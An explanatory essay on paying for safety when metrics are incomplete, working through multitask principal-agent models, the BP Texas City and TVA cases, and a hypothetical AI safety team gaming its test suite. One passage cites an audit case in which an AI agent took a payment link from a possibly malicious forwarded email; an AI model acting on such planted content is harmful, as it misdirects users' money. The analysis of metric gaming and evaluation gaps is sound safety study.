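# Paying people for safety when the metrics are incomplete

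## Why paying for measured safety can reduce unmeasured safety

Many organisations tie part of their employees' pay to a safety record, such as the number of injuries on a site or the share of tests that a product passes. Economists study these arrangements as a principal-agent problem. The principal wants the work done and sets the pay, and the agent is the person or team that does the work. Effort is whatever the agent puts into the job that the principal values and cannot observe directly. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word "effort" too literally, since the same model covers a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive serving a board.

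The principal cannot see effort, so she bases pay on a metric, a recorded quantity that effort influences. The contract is the rule that turns the metric into pay, such as a salary plus a bonus for each injury-free month. Contracts nearly always leave something out, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why. The people who draft a contract cannot foresee every circumstance, planning for the ones they do foresee costs money, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, because it has no exception for a hurricane that stops the seller from delivering or for peas that arrive rotten. In a safety contract, the missing part is usually the safety that nobody has found a way to measure.

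### One task and several

When a job consists of one task, pay affects only how hard the agent works, and a stronger reward brings more effort. The principal's main difficulty is that the metric also moves for reasons outside the agent's control. This makes the agent's income risky, and the principal has to compensate the agent for that risk.

When a job has several tasks, pay also affects which ones the agent does. The leading example in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is a dispute of the time over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their students' success. Opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills that standardised exams cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and students' speaking and writing. The supporters treated teaching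 as a single task. If it includes both tested and untested work, both predictions can come true, because a teacher may work longer hours and still teach less of what the exam leaves out.

Paying for measured work can reduce unmeasured work even when everyone is honest. If a teacher earns a bonus for test scores, each hour she gives to class debate is an hour she could have used to earn more of that bonus. The effect depends on the two kinds of teaching competing for the same time and energy. When they help each other, as when sound grammar makes it easier to teach a class to write essays, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for test-score pay gets stronger.

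The argument also depends on teachers already doing some of the unrewarded work, since a bonus cannot reduce work that nobody was doing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in working, up to a limit, and that on a fixed salary they will divide their time as the employer prefers. That seems a fair assumption for safety staff, many of whom would presumably look for hazards without a bonus. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a flat wage can then be the best contract even where a reliable metric exists.

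### Three defects of a safety metric

A metric may omit part of the goal, it may be noisy, or people may be able to game it. These defects often occur together, but they have different causes, and fixing one may do nothing for another.

The BP refinery at Texas City is a well-documented case of safety incentives that omitted a major hazard. On 23 March 2005, during a startup, operators overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. Safety specialists separate personal safety, which concerns injuries such as those from slips and falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) concluded that BP management measured and rewarded personal safety rather than process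 safety. Managers raised the site's performance bonuses even though three people had died in accidents there in 2004. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". BP's refining executives had considered intervening further at the site but held back because its injury rates had improved.

Even a perfectly accurate injury rate would not have measured the condition of the equipment. But the case does not isolate the effect of the metric. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery a few months earlier found that staff thought production and staying within budget earned recognition before anything else, and BP's head office had asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005. The consultants did connect the neglect to what managers had to answer for. Injuries counted for or against a manager immediately,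 while the harm from spending too little on equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch".

Noise is variation in a metric that the agent's effort does not cause, and the same tower provides an example. The CSB found that in the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. A count of disasters would still have given those crews a perfect score. The deviations in March 2005 were similar but more serious, so the earlier clean record depended partly on luck as well as on the crews' practices, and a bonus for that record would have rewarded both.

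Gaming means improving a metric without improving what it is meant to track. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal power company, paid its contractor the Shaw Group safety bonuses based on injury rates at three nuclear sites. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* (2013), the contractor's safety manager understated the number and severity of injuries between 2004 and 2006. The trial evidence covered more than 80 injuries that he had not properly recorded, including broken bones and torn ligaments. The company collected over $2.5 million in bonuses on the false rates. It later repaid double that amount, and the manager was sentenced to 78 months in prison. Some employees testified that their medical treatment was denied or delayed because of the fraud, and the prosecutor said that workers had become more reluctant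 to report injuries and that employers had left hazards uncorrected.

More data reduces noise, because luck tends to average out over many months or many sites. It doesn't fix omission, because ten years of slip-and-fall records contain little more information about ageing pipework than one year does. If the principal responds to gaming by auditing the injury log, the log will be more accurate but will still leave out the pipework.

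### Why safety work is prone to all three

Severe harms are rare, so a principal who pays for the absence of explosions mostly pays for luck. A badly run plant can go years without one. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which former US Secretary of State James Baker chaired after the Texas City explosion, warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily show that all is well and may breed complacency. Paying on something more frequent, such as minor injuries, reduces the role of luck but leaves out process safety. The CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) reports that companies in 2005 typically relied on indicators of personal safety. US refiners and petrochemical companies have had a standard set of process safety indicators since 2010, so the omission is smaller than it was, though any set of measures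 still leaves something out.

Successful prevention leaves no record. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark an engineer at a car company made to them. They studied improvement programmes in more than a dozen cases, in industries that included chemicals and oil, and built simulation models from them. When managers press for output, workers make some of the time they need by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, but the process deteriorates only after a delay, and by then few people connect the deterioration with the earlier pressure.

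Repenning and Sterman give an example in which managers want six more productive hours a week from each worker. Workers find two by cutting breaks and idle time, and take the other four from improvement work. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and conclude that pressure works, overestimating its effect by a factor of three. The case studies concern production and product development rather than accident prevention, but maintenance is part of both. A safety bonus can create the same illusion, because the principal sees the metric improve but has no measure of the prevention work that workers stopped doing.

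The people whose pay depends on the safety record often write it. *Workplace Safety and Health*, a 2012 report by the US Congress's audit office (the GAO), explains that the US workplace safety regulator relies on workers to report injuries to their employers and on employers to record them accurately. Experts told the GAO that injury-rate bonuses might suppress reports, but the only two studies it found that had tested this detected no relationship.

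People also have reasons other than bonuses to keep quiet about incidents. The Texas City refinery's 2005 business plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. The CSB found eight earlier incidents involving the disposal system that failed in the explosion. Three appeared in no BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. A metric based on such reports can improve because fewer incidents occur or because people report a smaller share of them.

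### A safety team and its test suite

A hypothetical company sells an AI model and employs a safety team. The team divides its time between reducing the model's failures on a fixed test suite (a set of prompts and situations that the company chose in advance) and searching for failures that the suite misses. The company is the principal, and the team, treated as one person for simplicity, is the agent. The metric is the number of failures on the suite, so work on the suite is the measured task and the search is the unmeasured task. The company values both because a customer can run into either kind of failure.

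The example starts from a contract in which pay doesn't depend on the team's search for new failures, because the number of failures found is an unreliable measure of that search. A low count might mean that the product is sound or that the team searched half-heartedly, and a team paid per finding could fill its list with trivial ones.

Published work suggests that AI safety test suites miss real failures. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that when developers fix a set of harms in advance, even a thorough search within that set won't find a harm they left out. He found that non-English prompts exposed harms in a current model that English benchmarks missed. SafeAudit, the auditing tool in *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), generated a case in which an AI agent answered the right invoice but took the payment link from a different, forwarded email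 thread that may have been malicious.

*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) measures a similar gap in code written by language models. Among programs that passed every visible test, between 5.6 and 18.8 percent failed hidden ones, depending on the method that produced them. In one configuration, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the model received no error message and revised nothing. Five of them failed the hidden tests. A safety team with a perfect score on its test suite is in much the same position, because the suite gives it no further reason to look for problems.

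A high score can mislead for other reasons. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared results on a safety leaderboard with results on newly generated prompts and found five widely used models that scored at least 93 percent on the leaderboard but refused fewer than 70 percent of the new unsafe requests. It attributes the difference largely to the leaderboard's averaging of tests of whether a model refuses with tests of whether a filter flags its output. Adding more tests of these two kinds would not fix the problem, because the fault is in how the metric combines them. A model's ranking can also depend on which benchmark is used. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that different benchmarks rank the same systems in contradictory orders.

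The hypothetical team's metric also has the other two defects: it is noisy and can be gamed. Scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general capability, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), so the team's figures may improve because another department trained a larger model. Even if that improvement is welcome, it is noise in a measure of the team's own work. The team could also game the suite by training the model on the exact wording of the tests, which would remove the recorded failures but leave the underlying behaviour largely unchanged.

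Now suppose the company offers a bonus for each failure in the suite that the team fixes. An hour spent searching for unknown failures then costs the team the bonus it could have earned by working on the suite. The suite score rises whether the extra suite work replaces idle time or searching. The product gets safer if the work replaces idle time, but it may become less safe overall if the work replaces searching, because the team fixes more known failures and finds fewer new ones.

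## How strongly to reward the measured task

A larger bonus leads the safety team to do more work on the suite, but it also reduces their searching and makes their income riskier. The best size balances these effects. Holmstrom and Milgrom's algebra for finding it is short enough to follow in full, and it shows which facts about a job the answer depends on.

### The model with one task

Suppose first that the team works only on the suite. It chooses an amount of effort, t, at a personal cost C(t), which converts fatigue and lost leisure into money. The company gains B(t) but sees only a signal, the number of failures fixed:

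x = t + ε

Here ε is noise that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Pay is linear in the signal:

w = αx + β

The salary is β, and α is the bonus per failure fixed, so α is the incentive strength.

The team dislikes risk, and r measures how much. Holmstrom and Milgrom use an exponential utility function, under which this dislike stays the same however rich the agent becomes. When pay is normally distributed, an agent with this utility function values it exactly as much as a guaranteed sum equal to the average pay minus ½r times the variance of pay. The variance of pay here is α²σ², because pay moves by α whenever the metric moves by one. After the cost of effort, the contract is therefore worth this much to the team:

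αt + β − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

The company expects to keep B(t) − αt − β. When we add the two amounts, the payments from one side to the other cancel, which leaves the joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

The salary β doesn't appear in the surplus because it only affects how the two sides share it. Both sides therefore gain from choosing the α that makes the surplus largest. The last term is the cost of risk, which the company pays through a higher salary. Doubling the bonus quadruples this cost.

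The team works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, which means C′(t) = α. If each unit of effort is worth 1 to the company, a bonus of 1 would produce the ideal amount of work, but the team would carry a lot of risk. Holmström gives the best compromise in his lecture:

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²C″)

C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises as the team does more. When it is small, the team responds strongly to a bonus, so a higher α is worthwhile. α should be lower when the metric is noisier or the team is more cautious. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (Galanti, Bookseller and Ray, 2025) recovered this formula with a numerical solver for values of r from 0.001 to 100. This confirms the algebra but not the assumptions, because the solver makes the same ones.

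### Adding a task that the metric misses

Now let t₁ be effort on the suite and t₂ effort on searching for new failures. The metric still records only the suite, so x = t₁ + ε. The formula for two tasks needs some notation for rates of change:

- B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the company of one more unit of suite work and one more unit of searching.
- C₁ and C₂ are the costs to the team of one more unit of each.
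- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each of those costs rises as the team does more of the same task.
- C₁₂ is the amount by which a unit of one task raises the cost of a further unit of the other.

C₁₂ is positive if the tasks compete, as when a day of fixing known failures leaves the team too tired to look for new ones. It is negative if they help each other, perhaps because what the team learns from searching makes the fixes easier. If it is zero, the tasks are independent.

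The team now satisfies C₁ = α and C₂ = 0. The second condition holds because searching earns no bonus, so the team searches only until another unit would be a burden.

Suppose the company raises α just enough that the team does one more unit of suite work. The extra unit raises the marginal cost of searching, C₂, by C₁₂, so the team cuts its searching by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring C₂ back to zero. That cut lowers the marginal cost of suite work by C₁₂²/C₂₂, which partly offsets the increase of C₁₁ from the extra unit. The company must therefore raise α by the net increase, C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, to get one more unit of suite work.

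The company gains B₁ from that unit and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ through the reduced searching. The unit costs the team α, and it saves nothing by searching less, because C₂ was zero to begin with. The cost of risk rises by rσ²α for each unit of α, which comes to rσ²α(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) for the extra unit of suite work. At the best α, the gains and the costs are equal:

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − α = rσ²α(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

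Solving for α gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

**α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))**

Some scanned copies of the paper lose the square on C₁₂ in the denominator, which is enough to change the answers below.

The numerator is the value of suite work minus the value of the searching it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus to allow for risk, as in the formula for one task. The sign of C₁₂ determines whether the unmeasured task lowers or raises the bonus. If the tasks compete, each unit of suite work reduces searching, and the loss is greater the more the company values searching. Since nothing records the searching, the company can encourage it through pay only by reducing the reward for the suite. If the tasks help each other, suite work increases searching, and the value of that extra searching is added to the numerator, which raises the bonus.

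### The safety team's bonus in numbers

Let B₁ = 1, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and rσ² = 1. These values keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any real team.

| C₁₂ | B₂ | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | any value | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (competing) | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 (competing) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 (competing) | 3 | −0.29 |
| −0.5 (helping each other) | 1 | 0.86 |

When C₁₂ is 0.5, each unit of suite work displaces half a unit of searching. If searching is worth 2 per unit, the company loses as much as it gains and shouldn't pay a bonus. If searching is worth 3, the formula gives a negative α, which means charging the team for every failure it fixes. The team could avoid this charge by leaving failures unfixed. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when agents can freely lower their measured performance in this way, the best α is zero rather than negative.

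Better measurement has limited benefits. If the suite score contained no noise (σ² = 0), the best bonus with B₂ = 1 would rise from 0.29 to 0.5. With B₂ = 2 it would still be zero, because a bonus would displace searching even if it carried no risk.

The formula holds only if the team does some of both tasks. With the costs so far, it would do no searching, which takes effort and earns nothing. So let the team also get an intrinsic benefit of 1 from each unit of effort on either task, such as satisfaction or professional pride. With C₁₂ = 0.5, its cost is then:

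C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂

The intrinsic benefit makes every unit of work cheaper by the same amount. It leaves C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ as they were, so the bonuses in the table don't change. The conditions C₁ = α and C₂ = 0 become:

t₁ + ½t₂ = 1 + α

½t₁ + t₂ = 1

On a salary alone (α = 0), the team puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. With a bonus of 0.5, it puts 1.33 into the suite and 0.33 into searching. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67 and the expected number of fixes doubles, so a manager would see a harder-working team with a much better record, even though the team does half as much searching. The total benefit to the company rises from 1.33 to 1.67 if searching is worth 1 per unit, stays at 2.00 if it is worth 2, and falls from 2.67 to 2.33 if it is worth 3, but the metric improves by the same amount in all three cases.

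Without the intrinsic benefit, the team wouldn't search on a salary either, so the company should ignore B₂ and pay the one-task bonus of 0.5. The same is true of a team that gets an intrinsic benefit of 1 from each unit of suite work but only 0.5 from each unit of searching, because it does no searching even without a bonus. A bonus on the suite therefore does the most damage in a team that already searches willingly, so a company should find out how its team spends its time on a plain salary before adding a bonus.

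The company also has to guess B₂, and guessing too low can reduce the joint surplus more than guessing too high. If it pays a bonus of 0.29 because it believes B₂ is 1, but B₂ is actually 3, the joint surplus is 0.29 lower than with no bonus. The opposite mistake, paying no bonus when B₂ is 1, loses only 0.10. If the company thinks 1 and 3 are equally likely, it should use the average of 2 and pay no bonus. Low guesses are probably more common than high ones in safety work. Holmström says pressure for measurable exploration results likely contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and observes that a short delay in repairing a backup system may seem to carry very little risk.

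### When a fixed salary is best

In the table, the best bonus is zero only at a particular value of B₂, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 describes a whole class of jobs in which it is zero. Their example is home renovation. The owner can easily check whether the contractor finished on time, but not whether the contractor was courteous, careful and generous with advice. Renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive.

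The proposition needs three conditions, which I'll state for the safety team:

- **Effort is perfectly substitutable.** The team's cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂, and not on how the team divides it.
- **The unmeasured task is essential.** If the team does no searching, the product is worth nothing, whatever its suite score.
- **The team is willing to do some work without a bonus.** On a salary it would choose a total of t̄, the point at which further work becomes a burden.

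Under these conditions the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the agent is risk-neutral (r = 0). The proof compares the cases where α is positive, zero and negative.

If α = 0, the team works t̄ in total and doesn't mind how it divides that effort, so it follows the company's wishes. The company picks the division with the highest benefit, B\*, which is positive because that division includes some searching. Nobody bears any risk, and the joint surplus is B\* − C(t̄).

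If α is positive, however small, the team can raise its expected pay by moving an hour from searching to the suite, without raising C. It therefore moves every hour, so the benefit falls to zero and the surplus is −C(t₁) − ½rα²σ². This can't be higher than −C(t̄), because t̄ is the total that minimizes C. The bonus therefore reduces the surplus by at least B\*.

If α is negative, the team avoids the suite and spends all of t̄ on searching. The company could have asked for that division under a fixed salary, without exposing the team to risk, so a negative α can't do better either. Risk aversion appears in the proof only as an extra cost of bonuses, which is why the result survives without it. ∎

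Suppose the team will happily work 40 hours a week, and the product's value is the square root of (suite hours × search hours). If the company pays only a salary, it asks for 20 hours of each and gets a value of 20. If it also offers one cent per fix, the team spends all its time on the suite and the value drops to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that renovation contracts may also lack a completion bonus because owners often change the design partway through, which would void the clause. The missing bonuses are therefore consistent with both their theory and this simpler explanation.

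### What changes when a condition fails

No real team would stop searching for a one-cent bonus. The prediction is this extreme because it assumes the two tasks are perfect substitutes (C₁₂ = 1), and it becomes less extreme if the tasks tire people in somewhat different ways. In general, the team stops searching when the bonus reaches 1/C₁₂ − 1, which shrinks to zero as C₁₂ approaches 1. In the numerical example, that threshold is 1 when C₁₂ = 0.5 and about 0.11 when C₁₂ = 0.9. For most safety teams, the tasks are presumably partial substitutes, so a small bonus does limited harm and may be worth paying.

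If searching is useful but not essential, the company may do best without it. Suppose C₁₂ = 0.9 and B₂ = 1, with the same intrinsic benefit as before. The formula gives a bonus of 0.08, which yields a joint surplus of 1.60. A bonus of 0.5 ends the searching but yields 1.75. The formula excludes this option because it covers only contracts under which the team does both tasks. A company whose model recommends films could reasonably give up the searching. If the model helps to run medical equipment, a single undiscovered failure might outweigh the suite's entire value, so the assumption that searching is essential is more realistic.

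Suppose the team won't work at all on a fixed salary. A bonus will get it to do only suite work. If searching is essential, suite work is worthless by itself, and the company has to find some other way to get the searching done, such as a supervisor who can judge it. If searching isn't essential, the company faces the ordinary one-task problem and should pay a bonus.

Willingness to work can come from ambition as well as from interest in the job. Holmström stresses that employees want appreciation and try to impress whoever decides on promotions. This ambition may keep a salaried team searching, but it can also lead the team to focus on whatever its managers can see most easily. If promotions at the company follow the suite score, the effective α is above zero even when the contract pays a flat salary. He adds that modest bonuses can have surprisingly strong effects, because attaching money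 to a measure shows employees what management wants. The model leaves out this effect. It also assumes that a bonus doesn't change how much people enjoy the work, which needs to be checked against the evidence on metric-based pay.

Proposition 1 also assumes that no metric records the searching. Holmström's lecture considers a second metric that does record it, but noisily. If effort is perfectly substitutable and both tasks matter, the company has to pay the same rate for each, since the team would otherwise drop the task that pays less. The noise makes pay at that rate risky, so the rate must be low. As the noise grows, the rate falls towards zero, and in the limit the company pays only the fixed salary.

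Strong rewards for the measured task are also more dangerous when the company, rather than the worker, bears the consequences of neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare chain-owned fast-food restaurants with franchised ones. Managers of chain-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive based on sales or profit, while franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest. Franchisees who neglect their restaurants damage their own asset, so rewarding them strongly for current sales is less dangerous. A safety team is much closer to the salaried manager's position, because it can't bear the losses from a failure it missed, which may be many times its lifetime earnings.

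### Does the result depend on linear pay?

So far the company has chosen only among linear contracts. Holmström recounts a contract, found by the economist James Mirrlees, that does better when the team makes a single choice of effort and the noise is normally distributed. It pays the team a fixed sum unless the result falls below a very low cutoff, in which case the team faces a severe penalty. Extremely bad results are far more likely when the team slacks, so the threat motivates the team to work hard, and a team that does so almost never suffers the penalty. By lowering the cutoff and raising the penalty, the company can get as close as it likes to the outcome it would achieve if it could observe effort directly.

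Nobody pays a safety team this way, and Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, offered a reason. Real agents watch their results build up and adjust their effort as they go, which lets them exploit any contract with a cutoff. Holmström's example is a salesperson with a monthly target, who may push sales into the next month if the target is already safe or out of reach. A safety team with a bonus for reaching 90 percent on the suite could time its fixes in the same way. Under linear pay, the next fix is always worth the same amount, so the team gains nothing by timing it. In the 1987 model, where the agent adjusts effort continuously and has the exponential utility function described above, the best contract is linear.

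This defence is less robust than it looks. Müller (2000), in *Asymptotic efficiency in dynamic principal-agent problems*, let the agent revise effort at separate moments instead of continuously. However close together these moments were, the principal could again get arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome, so linear pay lost its advantage. Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, partly restored that advantage. They showed that linear pay is approximately optimal with separate moments if the agent can destroy profits unnoticed. For a safety team, the equivalent would be holding back a fix, which seems easy. Edmans and Gabaix obtained similarly simple contracts without assuming exponential utility, normal noise or continuous time, in a setting where the agent acts after seeing each period's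 noise.

In Sannikov's (2008) continuous-time model of a long career, the best contract is very different from a fixed rate per unit of output, because the agent eventually retires on constant pay and makes no further effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. An annual safety bonus is within that range.

A separate defence of linear contracts applies when the principal knows only some of the actions open to the agent. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that a linear contract then gives the principal the best guaranteed profit. As *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains, the agent receives a fixed share of the output, so anything unexpected that the agent does to earn more also earns more for the principal. If the agent's share is one quarter, the principal keeps three dollars for every dollar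 she pays.

That argument doesn't carry over to the safety team, because its bonus is a share of the suite score, not of the product's real safety. An unexpected action, such as training the model on the exact wording of the tests, can raise the team's pay without benefiting the company. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends the case for linear pay to several tasks and a principal who knows only the average result of each level of effort. But every task in Zuo's model has its own signal, so the agent has no unmeasured task to neglect.

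Linear pay can also be a poor approximation of the best contract. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example with three possible outcomes in which the best contract pays only for the top one and earns the principal 3.5, while no linear contract earns her more than 3. In the worst case, the best contract earns n times as much as the best linear one, where n is the number of actions the agent can choose from. They also warn that optimal contracts are sensitive to small errors in what the principal believes about the job, and may pay the agent less for a better result. A company that is guessing at B₂ and C₁₂ doesn't know enough to fine-tune an optimal contract.

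The size of the bonus in the numerical example therefore depends on linear pay, but the fixed-wage result does not. Suppose a contract of any shape bases the team's pay on the suite score alone, and the team still does some searching. Searching has no effect on its pay, so the team continues only until further work would be a burden. If its cost depends only on total effort, that point is t̄, as it is on a fixed salary. The company could have asked for the same division of effort under a salary, without the risk. If the contract leads to no searching, the product is worthless. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, no bonus based on the suite score alone, whatever its shape, is better than a fixed salary.

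## Checking whether a metric points toward the real goal

In the fixed-wage result, the suite score left out one task. More often, a metric covers several tasks but weights them wrongly. A count of hazards fixed, for example, gives a loose handrail the same weight as a corroded pressure valve. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) evaluates such a metric by its distortion, which depends on how well the rewarded mix of work matches the valuable mix, and its risk, which comes from noise.

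### The angle between the metric and the goal

Suppose the safety team now divides its work between minor hazards and severe ones, with efforts t₁ and t₂. One more unit of each is worth f₁ and f₂ to the company and raises the metric by g₁ and g₂:

value = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂

x = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + ε

We can treat f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂) as two arrows drawn from the same point. The product f·g is f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and |g|² is g₁² + g₂², the squared length of g.

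The team's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂², or ½|t|². Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, uses the same cost function and notes that it rules out tasks that compete for the agent's attention. This makes C₁₂ zero in the earlier formula, so a bonus for minor hazards takes no effort away from severe ones. Any loss arises only because the bonus leads to the wrong mix of work.

Start with a risk-neutral team. One more unit of work on minor hazards earns αg₁ and costs t₁, so the team chooses t₁ = αg₁ and, for the same reason, t₂ = αg₂. Its effort always lies along the arrow g, and the bonus only determines how far along. The joint surplus is:

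f·t − ½|t|² = α(f·g) − ½α²|g|²

This is largest when f·g − α|g|² = 0, which gives the best bonus:

**α = f·g / |g|²**

At that bonus the surplus is (f·g)² / 2|g|². If the company could direct the team's effort itself, it would choose t = f and get ½|f|². Dividing the first amount by the second gives the share of the attainable surplus that the contract achieves:

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g. Baker measured alignment by the cosine of θ, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squared the cosine so that the measure equals this share. The length of g doesn't affect the share. If the company awards ten points per fix instead of one, g becomes ten times as long, but the best bonus per point falls to a tenth of what it was.

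Suppose a unit of work on severe hazards is worth three times as much as a unit on minor ones, so that f = (1, 3). The attainable surplus is then ½(1 + 9) = 5.

| What the metric counts | g | Angle | Best bonus | Effort on minor, severe | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor hazards only | (1, 0) | 72° | 1 | 1, 0 | 10% |
| All hazards equally | (1, 1) | 27° | 2 | 2, 2 | 80% |
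| Severe hazards only | (0, 1) | 18° | 3 | 0, 3 | 90% |
| Severe hazards double | (1, 2) | 8° | 1.4 | 1.4, 2.8 | 98% |

A company that pays equally for all hazards gets too much work on minor ones and too little on severe ones, but its surplus is 4, compared with 0.5 if it counts only minor hazards. The weights don't have to be exact, since counting severe hazards double when they are worth triple loses only 2 percent of the surplus. Better metrics usually cost money, and *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan, 2015) treats a smaller θ as something the principal can buy. In this example, the company should be willing to pay up to 3.5 to switch from counting only minor hazards to counting all hazards equally.

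Baker reached the same conclusion earlier, in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), using a model with only one kind of effort. Its effects vary with circumstances, which the agent learns after signing the contract but before starting work. An inspector paid by the number of defects found will work hardest at sites where defects are easy to find, and the company benefits only if those are also the sites where inspection matters most. The formulas are the same, except that they use averages over circumstances instead of sums over tasks. If effort is worth 1 at half the sites and 3 at the other half, but moves the metric only at the first half, the contract again achieves 10 percent.

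### Noise and the angle together

If the team dislikes risk, the surplus also includes the risk cost ½rα²σ², and the best bonus becomes the one that Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, take over from Baker:

α = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

Budde shows that the share of the attainable surplus is then a product of two factors:

cos²θ × 1 / (1 + rσ²/|g|²)

The second factor depends on how strongly effort moves the metric relative to the noise. Suppose rσ² is 1 for both the equal count and the severe-hazard count. The equal count achieves 80 percent × 0.67, or 53 percent. The severe-hazard count has the smaller angle but achieves only 90 percent × 0.5, or 45 percent, because half of the team's work no longer affects it.

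Companies often deal with noise by measuring something narrower. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2007) gives the example of judging a chief executive on accounting figures instead of the stock price, which reduces risk but encourages short-term thinking. Paying on minor injuries because severe ones are too rare to measure reliably is the same kind of choice. In the hazard example, it is a poor choice over a wide range. Even if the minor-hazard count had no noise, the severe-hazard count would do better until its rσ² exceeded 8. Gibbons goes further and concludes that alignment matters more than noise, but he assumes a risk-neutral agent, who is indifferent to noise in pay.

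### Tasks that differ in difficulty

The angle is a reliable guide only if the tasks are equally difficult and don't affect each other. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, proved that otherwise a perfectly aligned metric can be worse than a misaligned one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the difficulty of severe-hazard work rises nine times as fast as that of minor-hazard work (C₂₂ = 9). The best plan then includes much less severe-hazard work, and paying on minor hazards alone achieves 50 percent of the attainable surplus, compared with 10 percent when the two tasks are equally difficult. People also differ in what they find difficult. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, shows that which of two metrics is better can depend on who is being paid.

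When tasks interact, the relevant angle is between the effort the metric produces and the effort the company would choose. In Budde's example, the principal values only one task, the metric counts two equally, and each task makes the other easier. The angle between f and g gives a share of 50 percent, but the true figure is 75 percent because even the ideal plan includes some of the task that has no value in itself. Competition between tasks can lower the share. If minor and severe hazards compete slightly (C₁₂ = 0.2), the equal count's share falls from 80 to about 73 percent.

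A company that can't align its metric more closely with the real goal may be able to choose a different person for the job. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) finds that firms do best to hire managers whose own preferences lean toward whatever the firm measures poorly. The firm can then reward the well-measured part strongly and rely on the manager's preferences to protect the rest.

### Why past correlation misleads

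Checking whether a metric has moved with the goal in the past can be misleading, because the correlation depends on what caused those movements, and a bonus adds a new cause.

Outside events may have moved both. Gibbons cites Baker's example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price, which rise and fall together with the business cycle. The correlation is high, but earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has a reason to ignore the long run. Similarly, the safety team's suite score could track customers' experience because a better model from another department improves both. If the team's own effort never varied during the period on record, the correlation can't be used to learn about f and g. It could be close to 1 for the minor-hazard count, which achieves 10 percent, and zero for a perfectly aligned metric whose noise is unrelated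 to anything else the company cares about.

The correlation can mislead even when effort did cause the movements. Suppose some teams were more diligent than others and did equal amounts of extra work on both kinds of hazard. Each additional minor hazard fixed then came with a unit of severe-hazard work, so it was associated with 4 units of value, and the minor-hazard count tracked value perfectly. Once the company pays on that count, the extra effort goes only to minor hazards, and each additional fix brings 1 unit of value. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) distinguishes the overall correlation from the correlation "at the margin", meaning for changes from the status quo, and only the latter matters for a bonus.

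### How a metric degrades once someone pays on it

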